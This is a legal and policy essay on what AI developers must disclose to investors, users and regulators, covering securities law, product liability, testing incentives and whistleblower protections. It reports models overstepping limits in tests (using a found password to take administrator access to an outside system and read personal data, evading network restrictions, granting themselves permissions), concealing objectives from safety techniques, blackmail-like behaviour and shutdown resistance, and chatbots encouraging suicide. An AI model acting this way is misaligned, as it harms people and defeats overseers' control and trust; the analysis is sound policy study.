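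According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had accessed outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model, faced with an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to a stranger's system, changed its settings and read someone's personal data. NDTV calls these failures "previously undisclosed", but Anthropic had announced three such breaches in July. The earlier announcement matters legally because investors can't easily claim that a company hid something it had already published.

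Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* cites page 48 of the filing for the breaches and page 52 for a training delay. The other entries in this comparison come from other accounts, including Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

| Subject | What Anthropic reported as an event | What it presented as a possibility |
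|---|---|---|
| Outside systems | Four models gained unauthorized access during tests | Autonomous systems could cause harm at scale without human intervention |
| Theft of a model | Anthropic delayed training a new base model by more than a month to improve its defences | Further pauses could delay revenue |
| Misuse | A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, with a few successes | People could use its models to develop weapons |
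| Oversight | Models became better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives | Anthropic may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned |

This is much closer to what the Ninth Circuit wanted than Alphabet's reports were. But Anthropic sometimes groups its own models with the rest of the industry's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports the company's disclosure that AI models generally, "including its own", have behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Diario Popular describes a similar passage about systems that evaded network restrictions or gave themselves permissions. Investors learn that such behavior has occurred, but not necessarily how often it occurred at Anthropic.

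The distinction between possible and observed behaviour is also easy to miss. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes blackmail and resistance to shutdown as things models "could" do, although Mills and Diario Popular report that Anthropic had already observed such behaviour.

Investors can't tell from the filing alone whether it omits a worse event. Anthropic also warned that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its models' abilities until afterwards, because its indicators can lag. That warning protects the company against a claim that it promised to notice in time, but it wouldn't excuse hiding an acceleration that staff had already found.

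The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report overlooked the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. In a correction, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Under section 11, a company could be liable for a material error of that kind in a registration statement, even if the error was honest. Under Rule 10b-5, investors would have to show that someone knew of the gap or recklessly ignored it.

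### The offering and its aftermath

Anthropic updated the filing before the sale. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) cites revenue figures from the filing as of October 31, five days after the first public version. The company also increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares. A court would judge the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so an omission that Anthropic corrected before then wouldn't count against the company.

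Investors paid $83 a share on November 18, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). By the close on November 20 they had fallen to $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

Section 11 damages can't exceed the offering price minus the value of the shares when the investor sues, or minus the sale price if the investor has sold them. At $88.30, the shares were above the $83 offering price, so even an investor who had paid $111.50 the day before would have had no damages to claim. If the price fell to $70 because of an undisclosed danger, each investor could claim at most $13 a share. For all 980 million shares, the maximum would be about $12.7 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic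 could prove had another cause.

Some buyers would struggle to claim anything, because under *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), section 11 protects only people who can trace their shares to the registration statement. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that insiders could sell up to 316 million shares from outside the offering on the first trading day. If they sold all of them, those shares would make up about a quarter of the shares newly on the market. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), a federal appeals court refused to accept probability as proof that shares came from the offering, even for investors who bought when more than 99% of the available shares did. People who bought directly from the underwriters wouldn't have this problem.

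On December 1, the Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic was delaying training by at least six weeks to make sure the model met safety standards. Anthropic had warned investors that it might pause training again. That warning was accurate if Anthropic decided on the delay after the sale, but if it had already decided when the registration statement took effect, investors could argue that "might" was misleading, as they did against Alphabet. The closeness of the dates doesn't show when Anthropic decided.

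OpenAI hasn't published a comparable filing. On June 8 it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft and hadn't decided when to sell shares. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported in September that the company had postponed its IPO. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, the finance chief had told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027. Until OpenAI goes public, its investors can sue under Rule 10b-5, which also covers private sales, but not under section 11.

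### Selling shares while knowing of a risk

An insider who has material information that the public lacks must disclose it or abstain from trading. *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968) established this rule. In November 1963, the company drilled a test hole in Ontario and found exceptionally rich ore. It kept the discovery secret so that it could buy the surrounding land cheaply. The court accepted this as a legitimate reason for secrecy. Meanwhile, several executives and employees, including a geologist, bought the company's shares. The court treated their eagerness to buy as evidence that they thought the drilling result was important.

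After a failed safety test, an insider instead wants to sell before the price falls. An evaluator usually can't disclose her employer's confidential results, so in practice she must keep her shares. The rule against insider trading protects the person who would have bought them. It doesn't require the company to tell the public anything, and a colleague who doesn't know about the test may still sell.

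Anthropic's staff could first sell shares on November 19. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares that day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. An employee with $3 million in shares could sell $300,000 on the first day. If she knew of a hidden danger that would lower the price by 10% once public, selling would save her $30,000 at the buyer's expense. She would be breaking the law if the danger was material, even if her manager had labelled the finding preliminary.

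After these two opportunities, most employees must use a 10b5-1 plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The SEC requires directors and officers to wait at least 90 days between making a plan and selling, and ordinary employees at least 30 days. Anthropic extends the 30 days to 60 for many employees. An employee who made her plan before learning of a danger can let the sale go ahead. If she knew of the danger when she made the plan, waiting doesn't help her, because the plan is a defence only for people who had no inside information at that time.

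Plans that commit staff to their share sales in advance could make it easier for a developer to discuss bad results. Mint cites an adviser to Anthropic employees who thinks executives can speak more openly when staff have such plans. Without them, a manager might limit who sees a failed test so that fewer colleagues lose the right to sell.

But a fixed sale date can give someone a reason to delay disclosing a flaw. Suppose the manager's plan will sell $500,000 of his shares on March 15, and he learns of a serious flaw on March 1. He doesn't have to cancel the sale, and he will get a better price if nobody hears about the flaw for two weeks. The SEC tightened its rule in 2022 to require people to act in good faith throughout a plan. If he hid the flaw to protect his sale, he could lose the defence. But it would be hard to prove that was why he hid it if the finding was still officially under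 review.

### Warning the people who use the model

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but not to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to cover the risks to shareholders. The duty to inform users comes mainly from tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

A maker must give reasonable warnings about foreseeable dangers in its product. In California, under *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), a maker can be strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for failing to warn of a danger it knew about or that the best available science could have revealed. A negligence claim instead depends on what a reasonable maker would have known and done. Under either claim, a user doesn't have to prove that an executive read a particular test result or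 that anyone looked at the alerts on a monitoring dashboard.

The user must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Someone who reads a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" may not realize that a model often gives wrong drug doses. But a developer that displayed every known fault would bury the serious ones, and people would stop reading. A specific warning when a user asks about medication would probably help more than a long list in the terms of service.

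Many states also recognise a duty to warn after a sale. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of product liability law, it applies when a seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk and a reasonable seller would warn people. Courts consider whether the seller can identify and reach users, whether users already know of the danger, and whether the risk justifies the cost of a warning. These conditions fit a chatbot well because its developer can warn every user the same day, whereas a carmaker may have to trace second-hand owners. Warning users would be harder for a developer that had published its model's weights, because it might not know who was running copies.

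### Whether a model is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and lawyers disagree about whether a model is one. Developers can argue that a chatbot provides a service and that its answers are expression, like the contents of a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. The judges worried that such liability would discourage people from publishing ideas. They distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might also be a product.

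A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by a mother whose son had died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. The judge let product liability claims proceed if they concerned the app's design, such as a lack of age checks, but not if they concerned the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction. The distinction is difficult to apply because a developer's design choices determine what a chatbot tends to say.

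The argument for treating a model as a product is that a company designs it, sells it to millions of people and knows far more about its faults than they do. Those are the usual reasons for strict liability. If a court rejects that argument, a user can still claim negligence. In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive settles whether a model is a product by expressly covering software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

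### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-4o model, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They claim that the product was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users.

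Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI knew. The parents allege that its software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. They also allege that OpenAI shortened GPT-4o's safety testing to launch before a rival. In October 2025 they added a claim that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the model's rules on conversations about suicide.

OpenAI denied causing his death in its answer that November. It argued that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms by getting around safeguards, and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. These arguments might persuade a jury that OpenAI did not cause his death. But the third could also support the parents' point that the system detected the danger, because OpenAI is relying on how often ChatGPT responded to that danger.

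Similar claims have followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes another, by the parents of Bowen Wan, who allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from seizure medication. The Wan case joins a coordinated group of product liability claims over GPT-4o, which lets one judge manage questions the cases share, such as whether the model is a product.

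Wan's parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. They cite its public rulebook for its models, in which refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is a firm rule that users can't override, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. OpenAI can reply that recognising a copied text is easier than deciding which health questions are safe to answer. It called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that it had discontinued the model, GPT-4o, which it removed from its consumer app on February 13, 2026, the day after Wan reportedly died.

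### Deceptive safety claims

Consumer law gives some protection to users who haven't been injured. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their choice. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them, and a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In the invented case, an advertisement that the model had "passed all its safety tests" would be deceptive even if the marketing team believed it. Private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, but many states have similar laws that individuals or the state attorney general can use. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on one of these laws.

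The FTC has applied the rule to safety claims about AI. In 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI-powered scanners detected weapons at schools and other buildings. Evolv agreed to a settlement that barred it from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

A company can also break consumer law by staying silent about a known danger, as the FTC decided in its 1984 case against International Harvester. The company had known for years that hot fuel could spray from some of its tractors when a farmer opened the tank, and it had not warned owners adequately. The FTC found the silence unfair because a few people had suffered terrible burns, farmers couldn't avoid a danger they didn't know about, and a warning would have cost little. It found that the silence was not deceptive, because the company had made no misleading claim.

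A developer that knew its chatbot sometimes recommended dangerous drug doses would be in much the same position as the tractor maker. The case is harder when a test suggests that a model could help build a biological weapon, because most of the people at risk aren't its users, and an attacker could learn from a detailed public warning which model to try.

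## Whether duties tied to knowledge discourage testing

The FTC could fault International Harvester for its silence because the company had known for years that its tractors could spray hot fuel. But if liability depends on knowledge, a company can protect itself by not looking for risks. An AI developer worried about lawsuits might run fewer safety tests, and a disclosure law could then leave both the developer and the public knowing less.

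### The cost of looking

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious defect. A test to settle the question costs $5 million. If the test finds a defect, disclosing it costs another $100 million in delays and lost sales. If a defect goes undisclosed and the law holds the developer responsible, the expected liability is $500 million.

A developer that tests and discloses always pays the $5 million and has a one in ten chance of paying the $100 million, so its average cost is $15 million. The cost of not testing depends on the rule.

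| Choice | Average cost if only actual knowledge creates liability | Average cost if the developer is also liable for what it should have known |
|---|---|---|
| Test, and disclose any defect | $15 million | $15 million |
| Test, and hide any defect | $55 million | $55 million |
| Don't test | Nothing | $50 million |

If the duty to disclose covers only risks the developer actually knows about, the developer saves $15 million on average by not testing. If the duty also covers risks the developer should have known about (constructive knowledge), the developer saves $35 million by testing.

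These figures assume that the test never gives a wrong answer, that disclosure ends the developer's liability, and that claimants can always prove what the developer knew. They also assume that a court would always find that a developer that didn't test should have known of the defect, and that the developer cares only about average costs and can afford to pay them. The most important assumption is that testing has no other benefit, such as helping the developer fix the model, win customers or avoid a scandal.

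In practice, testing has other benefits. Suppose an undetected defect would also cost the developer $200 million in lost business, which it could prevent by finding the defect first. Not testing would then cost $20 million on average even if the law punished only actual knowledge, so the developer would do better to test. In this example, testing is worthwhile without a legal incentive only if the lost business exceeds $150 million.

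Courts are also less predictable than the table suggests. If a court might excuse the developer for not testing, the $50 million shrinks accordingly. The developer still has a reason to test if it thinks the chance of being held responsible is above 30%. Cheaper disclosure would lower that threshold. If disclosure cost $20 million, testing and disclosing would cost $7 million on average, and a 14% chance would be enough. But under a rule limited to actual knowledge, this developer would have no reason to spend $5 million on the test even if disclosure were free.

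A rule covering constructive knowledge (what the developer should have known) also makes hiding a result less useful, because claimants don't need to prove that anyone read it. If only actual knowledge counts, a developer that has found the defect saves money by hiding it whenever claimants have less than a 20% chance of proving that it knew.

Such a rule would not require every possible test either. If the chance of a defect were 1%, testing and disclosing would cost $6 million on average, and not testing would cost $5 million. A court might well decide that a reasonable developer would have skipped that test.

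The objection is therefore strongest against rules that depend on what a company has actually discovered, as California's incident rule may. It is weaker against the duty to warn users, which can also cover dangers the developer didn't know about. Even under that duty, a manager's incentives may differ from the company's. If his bonus depends on the launch date, he bears part of the cost of disclosure now, while any lawsuit may come after he has left.

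### What the economic models add

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared how different liability rules affect a company's decision to investigate risks. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, he found that strict liability leads companies to gather the socially optimal amount of information. Under that rule, a company pays for the harm it causes regardless of what it knew, so it gains nothing from ignorance and can use what it learns to choose better precautions. Under negligence, the result depends on details such as whether a court considers only the precautions a company took or also its decision not to investigate.

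Insurance can weaken these incentives. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a company may prefer not to know about a risk even though the information is free. A company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous can buy insurance at a price reflecting the average risk. If it investigates, it might learn that its costs will be much higher. The model assumes that companies dislike this kind of gamble, which probably describes a small start-up better than a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

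A law can also discourage testing by requiring companies to publish the results. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how much harm their products will cause. The paper first assumes that the companies aren't liable for that harm. In that case, mandatory disclosure lets consumers learn everything the companies know, but fewer companies investigate than under voluntary disclosure, because they can't publish only the good results.

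In this model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. The advantage of voluntary disclosure is that consumers hear more good news, so some buy a safe product they would otherwise have avoided. That is a weak argument for letting an AI developer hide a dangerous test result. However, companies in the model can't use a bad result to make their products safer. A real developer might quietly fix a flaw that it would not have found if a disclosure law had discouraged it from testing.

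Polinsky and Shavell find that the two systems are equivalent under strict liability. Consumers expect full compensation for any harm, so information about the risk doesn't change what they buy. This result is hard to apply to the worst AI risks, because money can't compensate someone who has died, and many of the victims may never have used the model.

They also point out that a government able to regulate testing perfectly could require disclosure without discouraging anyone from investigating. Real testing rules cover only some risks. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not how toxic the smoke is.

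### Why silence is hard to interpret

If customers knew that every developer had tested its model, they would take silence as a sign of a bad result. Developers with the best results would publish them, those with the next best would publish to avoid being assumed to have done worse, and eventually only those with the worst results would have a reason to keep quiet. Dye (1985) argues in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that managers still withhold information that would affect their company's share price because investors can't be sure the managers have any.

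Suppose 100 developers each have a 10% chance of having a defective model. Sixty of them run a perfect test, and the 54 that find no defect publish the result. The other 6 stay silent, as do the 40 that never tested. Of the 46 silent developers, 6 are hiding a defect and about 4 more have one without knowing it. A customer should therefore put the chance that a silent developer's model is defective at about 22%. Silence makes a developer look worse than the 10% average, but much better than admitting to a defect would.

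If 90 developers had tested instead, only 19 would be silent, and about 10 of those would have defective models, raising the chance that a silent developer's model is defective to 53%. Silence becomes more suspicious as testing becomes more common, so a rule requiring developers to announce which tests they had run would make bad results harder to hide, even without requiring them to publish the scores.

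The same problem arises inside a company. A chief executive who hears nothing about a test can't tell whether the model passed, it failed and a manager withheld the result, or nobody has run the test yet.

Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor couldn't certify that a company knows nothing, whereas a government may be able to find out by issuing subpoenas and compelling testimony under oath. A mandatory disclosure rule needs some power of this kind, since a company could otherwise falsely claim that it had never run the test.

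### The objection applied to AI

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of paying damages can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing harms. He accepts that this happens in every industry but finds it more troubling in AI because so much of the expertise and information is inside the companies. If they stop looking for ways a model might escape human control or help build a biological weapon, few outsiders could look instead.

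Under one of Ramakrishnan's proposals, a developer would gain little by arguing that it had never tested for an egregious behaviour. If a model behaved egregiously, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the user's family could take a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Ramakrishnan reasons that such behaviour strongly suggests that the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

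Ramakrishnan notes that proof of actual knowledge could justify punitive damages on top of compensation. A developer that finds a danger and does nothing could therefore pay more than one that never tested for it, which might give developers a reason not to test.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that any form of liability works for harms large enough to bankrupt the developer. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had only $120 million. Even if it were liable for what it should have known, it could lose no more than it had, so not testing would cost it $12 million on average, less than the $15 million for testing and disclosing. A large enough catastrophe would create the same problem for even the richest developer. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating these risks properly.

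This argument is theoretical and isn't evidence of how many tests developers have skipped. Developers test their models for many reasons, including to make them work. One that abandoned safety testing altogether would attract attention, so it is probably more likely to skip a particular follow-up test. In the invented case, the manager already has 8 dangerous answers in 100 trials. If the law counted only a confirmed finding as knowledge, he would have a reason not to order the 1,000 trials that could confirm the result.

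### The dispute over Meta's research

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has faced accusations that its lawyers restricted research for this kind of reason. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies, including findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Politicians and people suing the company then used Meta's own research against it, which they could not have done if Meta had never run the studies.

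In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had screened, and sometimes blocked, research on dangers to children in its virtual-reality products. Meta replied that its critics had put together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in the division that makes those products.

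The following month, Judge Yvonne Williams of Washington, D.C., considered similar accusations in a lawsuit against Meta by the District's attorney general over harm to teenagers. Meta wanted to keep certain communications with its lawyers confidential, but Williams ruled that the District could have them under the crime-fraud exception. This exception removes the usual protection from legal advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud. She found evidence that lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers to reduce Meta's liability. Meta said the exchanges were routine legal advice and that it had not deleted any research findings.

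Her ruling concerned access to evidence, not whether Meta had harmed teenagers or whether a particular study would have found a danger if the lawyers had not intervened. Lawyers can also have good reasons to restrict research on children, because privacy law limits what data a company may collect from them. Meta's 180 studies are evidence that it kept doing research, but the number doesn't show which questions the researchers had to leave out.

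The accusations suggest that lawyers may narrow a study or soften its conclusions more often than they cancel it. A rule that punished only a complete failure to test would not cover either practice.

### Three rules on when a company knows

Regulators in other industries have had to decide how much a company must know about a danger before it is required to report. The American rules differ for consumer products, medical devices and nuclear equipment.

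| | Consumer products (16 CFR Part 1115) | Medical device makers (21 CFR Part 803) | Nuclear facilities and suppliers (10 CFR Part 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they must report | A defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | A defect or violation that could create a substantial safety hazard |
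| Whose knowledge counts | Any employee who could be expected to appreciate what the information means | Usually any employee | A director or responsible officer, once staff have documented and evaluated the problem |
| Time to investigate | Normally up to 10 working days | No separate period | 60 days, after which an interim report is due if the evaluation is unfinished |
| Time to report | 24 hours after obtaining reportable information | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | 2 days after the officer receives the information, with a written report within 30 days |

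The consumer product rule deals most directly with deliberate ignorance. The Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company as knowing what it would have known if it had checked complaints and other information with due care. After 10 working days, the commission assumes the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have found, unless the company can show that it reasonably needed longer. A manager therefore can't delay the report by investigating slowly or not at all. The commission also tells companies not to wait for complete or accurate estimates of the risk.

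Under the medical device rule, the 30-day reporting period can start when a junior technician learns of an event. The 5-day period for urgent dangers usually starts only when a supervisor of technical or regulatory staff, or someone who handles reports of harm, realises that the company must act to protect public health. A malfunction can be reportable even if it injured nobody. But the duty to report begins only once the manufacturer learns of an event, so the rule does less about dangers that nobody has looked for.

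The nuclear rule allows the most time. Staff must evaluate a possible defect within 60 days of discovering it, and the company must tell a director or responsible officer about a reportable one within 5 working days after the evaluation ends. If staff can't finish in 60 days, the company must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission an interim report that describes the problem and gives a completion date for the evaluation. The rule's weakness is that discovery only counts once somebody completes a document identifying the problem. If an engineer never writes it down, the 60 days may never start, although the company could still be breaking its duty to have proper procedures.

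### How well these rules would fit AI

AI developers produce many test results, and these are often uncertain. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 safety tests on a new model, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the model has two real dangers that the tests detect. The developer will get about 12 alarms, 10 of them false. If it had to report every alarm within 24 hours, most of its reports would be wrong.

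A short investigation would remove most of the false alarms. If the developer repeated each test that raised an alarm, and the second test had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an average of only 0.1 false alarms would remain. Repeating a test on a model may take hours, whereas an engineer examining a faulty reactor part might need weeks. Ten working days would often be enough for an AI developer, and 60 days seems generous. But repeating a badly designed test doesn't help, because it will usually produce the same mistake. For difficult cases, the nuclear rule's interim report is a good example to follow, because the regulator learns of the problem while the company is still checking it.

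The Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million medical device reports a year. Since 2018 it has let manufacturers of many devices summarize certain malfunctions quarterly instead of reporting each one separately. An AI regulator could do the same for minor, repeated faults, such as a known way of getting a model to swear. It would still need to require separate reports of serious or unfamiliar dangers, because otherwise a manager could put an alarming result in a summary and delay the warning by months.

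A broad reporting duty can also discourage testing by making each finding more expensive for the company. The consumer product and medical device rules reduce this cost by letting companies report without admitting fault. In the earlier example, reducing the cost of disclosure lowered the minimum chance of liability that makes testing worthwhile from 30% to 14%.

In the invented case, the time limits would expire after the launch. The evaluator reads the failed test on a Wednesday, and the launch is on the Monday of the week after next. Ten working days would end two days after the launch, and the nuclear rule's 60 days would end more than six weeks after it. These periods suit products that are already in use. A rule for unreleased models would also have to require a report before release, or make the developer finish its evaluation before launching.

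The consumer product rule covers what a company should have known, which is its most useful part but would also be the hardest to apply to AI. A toy maker can look up established tests for small parts that might choke a child. AI developers have fewer settled standards, and after an accident a court may think that a test the developer didn't run was an obvious one to run. New York's incident rule avoids some of this uncertainty by covering only facts that the developer has learned, but that gives developers a reason not to look for problems. A regulator could instead list the tests that developers must run, but it would have to update the list often. Otherwise, developers could pass every required test while avoiding new questions about newer models.

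## How a finding can get past a conflicted manager

Holding a company legally responsible for what it should have known doesn't ensure that a test result reaches the people deciding on a launch. If the manager who has the result wants to keep it quiet, an employee has to report it another way. Whether that works depends on who receives the report, whether the manager can block it, and what protects the employee afterwards.

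### California's internal channel

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee who made a report each month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report.

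The manager in the invented case is neither an officer nor a director, so that exception doesn't apply to him. The company could ask him to investigate a report about his own conduct. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that the act doesn't explain what makes a channel "reasonable". A developer could put the channel under its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive whom a report might accuse.

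Anonymity also offers little protection when few people know a fact. Only the evaluator and her manager know about the 8 dangerous answers, so he would realise who had reported them. LawAI points out that the act doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the sender.

An employee doesn't have to use the anonymous channel. California law also protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The evaluator's conversation with her manager could therefore be protected, and so could a call to the head of safety. An email to a single director is less clearly protected, because directors normally act as a board and one alone may have no authority over staff. The list doesn't include journalists or outside testers such as METR.

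If the company punishes her for a protected report, she can sue. She must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company not to carry out the punishment while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider whether other covered employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

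### Who may report, and what danger they must see

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The evaluator and her manager almost certainly qualify, but a salesman who came across the failed test would not. The answer is less clear for people such as information security engineers, who protect a model's weights from theft. In the whistleblower part of the act, a theft of weights counts as an incident if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt, which supports including them. LawAI expects the definition to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but thinks a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models.

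A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which has the same high threshold here as in the incident rules. But she doesn't have to prove the danger is real or wait until it hurts someone. She would probably qualify if the 8 answers gave expert help with a pathogen, even though the true rate might be under the limit. She probably wouldn't if they gave individual patients the wrong drug doses, because the act counts only harm from a single incident.

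An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel. LawAI points out that someone who reports sincerely but without reasonable cause has used the channel properly, yet has no retaliation claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes her.

An older section of California's Labor Code also protects any employee, covered or not, who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, including SB 53. A marketing employee who sees that a published safety report leaves out a failed test could rely on this section. In the invented case, the developer may not have published anything false ten days before launch, so there may be no violation to report yet. A precise framework makes it easier for staff to report safely. If the framework set a deadline for escalating failed tests, the employee would have a violation to report as soon as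 the manager missed it.

### Objections to the California law

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) argues that the act's thresholds will deter employees with reasonable concerns and make lawsuits long and expensive. She also objects that the act doesn't specify back pay or damages and allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

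Part of her criticism overstates what the law requires. The list of critical safety incidents determines which employees are covered, based on their jobs, and a covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt. She treats the list as events that must happen before an employee's concern counts. She also leaves out the fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, which doesn't require an injury.

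Her objection to the threshold of 50 casualties is more convincing. LawAI observes that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths isn't serious enough to report, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. LawAI also thinks a fine of up to $10,000 for retaliation won't deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat, because she can seek damages and a court order.

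LawAI sees an advantage in limiting protection to covered employees, because the people responsible for a risk can usually judge it best. The limit is a reasonable way to avoid flooding the attorney general's office with poorly informed reports, but that doesn't justify leaving out a contractor who runs the same tests as an employee. Luskin notes that California courts allow lawsuits over dismissals that violate public policy, so employees who aren't covered may have another remedy.

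### Connecticut, Illinois and New York

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, requires large developers to set up a similar anonymous channel by January 1, 2027. Senders get "reasonable updates" instead of monthly ones, and the channel covers catastrophic dangers but not violations of the act. Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out a model evading its developer's control, one of the three kinds of behaviour on California's list. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

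In Connecticut, as in California, directors must receive the reports at least quarterly. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns that investors could use those reports to argue that a company knew its public statements about risk were false. It cites the investors' lawsuit against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. The court compared the public statements with what Cruise had to report to regulators, and let key claims proceed.

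Directors who want to show that they maintained a working information system would be making a mistake if they put as little as possible in the quarterly reports, as a cautious lawyer might want. If a report described the failed test accurately and the board then delayed the launch, the report would help the directors.

Illinois's channel, which starts on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's. Both states require an anonymous process and monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these as going beyond California. Illinois does go further by letting covered employees report to its emergency management agency as well as the attorney general.

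Enforcement looks weaker in Illinois. *SB 315* doesn't include retaliation among the violations that carry its $1 million penalty, and it creates no new right to sue. An employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has also covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general whistleblower law protects contractors as well as employees. It covers reports of a serious danger even if they don't identify a broken law. An evaluator in New York who found that a model could kill 10 people might be better protected than an evaluator in California.

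### Protection in Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. Someone impartial must handle each report, acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. An employee can also go straight to a public authority. The directive also protects contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks this last protection would matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

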